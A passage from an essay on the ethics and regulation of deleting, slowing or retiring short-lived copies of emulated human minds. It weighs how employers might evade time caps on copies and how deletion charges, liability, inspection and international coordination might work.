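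A copy could be retired at a slow speed instead of deleted. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly and cheaply. He thinks this could make some people comfortable with copying themselves for short jobs. Hanson told Fitch that people who are indignant about erasing spurs (copies made for short tasks) object much less when told the spurs will only be slowed down. He thinks they are too easily reassured, because emulations would resent a slower speed as a loss of status, and the retired would be like ghosts, present everywhere but out of touch and easy to ignore.

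AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that the main costs of an emulation are computing and memory. Halving a copy's speed roughly halves the computing she needs, but she still needs about as much memory, so below a certain speed, slowing her further saves little. Above that speed, slowing her makes each calendar year cheaper, but not each year she experiences. A copy who retires to a thousandth of human speed costs a thousandth as much to run for a year, but she experiences only 8.8 hours in that time.

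At that speed she would need 40,000 calendar years to live the forty years that deletion would have taken from her. She is unlikely to get that long, because Hanson warns that instability in the emulations' civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live, and suggests that the era might last only a year or two by the calendar. If her retirement ended with the era, she would experience between about 9 and 18 hours. At a millionth of human speed, where Hanson thinks cost still falls in proportion to speed, she would experience about 32 seconds per calendar year.

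A copy retired at a very slow speed can experience more time if somebody speeds her up later, when hardware is cheaper or her savings have grown. Otherwise, her retirement could be hard to tell apart from deletion. A law that required employers to retire their copies would therefore need to guarantee an amount of experienced time, because a hundred calendar years might give a very slow copy less than an hour.

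### Ways around a cap

Shulman's productivity scheme would also let an employer easily evade a limit on each run. For a job that takes longer than a worker's peak lasts, Shulman proposes saving a new snapshot once she has learned what she needs, then copying that snapshot for the subtasks. No copy would run for more than an hour, but after enough snapshots each new copy would wake with a year of memories that the original lacks.

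Under a one-day cap, Mara's employer could save the copy at the end of each day, restart her from the saved file a minute later and reset the counter to zero. The restarts need not harm her. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival, and a restart on the same computer seems no worse. The harm comes when the job ends and he deletes her. Although his records show that she is a day old, she has by then lived for a year apart from her original, and that year is lost.

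To prevent this, a rule would have to count back through every save and restart to the last moment the copy shares with a mind that will continue. It would also have to cover files that are not running. If the employer ends his hour-long copies but keeps the snapshot they came from, each copy loses an hour of unshared life. If he then deletes the snapshot, he destroys the year of training.

An employer might also try to reduce the loss by limiting a copy's social ties. Hanson expects spurs to deal mostly with one another, and he thinks they would be invisible by default in a shared space unless someone asked to see them. In large labour markets, he expects whole teams to start together, end or retire together, and socialise mostly among themselves. If a whole team ends at the same time, no member is left to miss the others.

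An employer who isolates a copy before deleting her spares other people some grief but does nothing for her. If deletion harms her by taking away forty years of future life, she loses the same forty years whether or not she has met anyone. If the harm is instead the loss of friendships and projects that her original doesn't share, the employer has reduced it only by preventing her from having any. A law that protected a copy only once she had formed a friendship would reward him for isolating her. A limit in hours at least counts the time she spends alone the same as any other time.

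Employers could get around a threshold set in hours, too. If the law protected copies after they had run for 16 hours, an employer with a 20-hour job could split it between two copies that ran for ten hours each. An employer whose job overran could delete the copy at 15 hours and 59 minutes.

A charge for each deletion could remove the advantage of deleting a copy just before it reaches the time limit. The charge might be a fixed sum plus an amount for every hour the copy has lived. An employer who replaced one year-long copy with 365 one-day copies would then pay the same hourly charges but 365 times as much in fixed sums. A legislator who thought that deleting a copy one second old already causes most of the loss would make the fixed sum large, and one who thought deletion was like forgetting would leave it out. Anyone who regards deletion as killing will object that employers should not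 be able to buy permission for it.

Copies near the end of their run may be hard to govern. Fitch raises the possibility that a spur about to retire might secretly break the law to benefit the emulation she came from. A prison sentence would not deter a copy whose employer will delete her at six. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, and suggest that penalties may have to fall on the group's goals or on whoever created the minds. If Mara's employer were held responsible for everything his copies did in their last hour, he would have some reason to offer them a future they would not want to risk.

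These rules would work only if someone could see what employers were running. Hanson thinks that controlling copying would take strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to achieve. Bostrom and Shulman expect that societies will have to monitor even privately owned computers if they can house digital minds. To protect legitimate secrets, they suggest a digital inspector who has full access, reports whether she has found a crime, and then discards her memories of the inspection. If she did this by returning to a saved state, she would lose everything she had experienced since the save, much as a deleted copy loses what it has experienced since the split. Hanson would use spurs for similar police work, so a government that banned one-day copies might want to exempt its own inspectors.

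Governments would also compete with one another. Shulman argues that if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed self-sacrificing copies could soon become much richer and stronger than the others, which might then drop their rules to keep up. Bostrom and Shulman likewise prefer several countries or companies to act together, because a burdensome rule could leave the most ethical unable to compete if only they adopted it. On Hanson's estimate, a country that banned spurs while its neighbours used them would pay two or three times as much as they did for most work.
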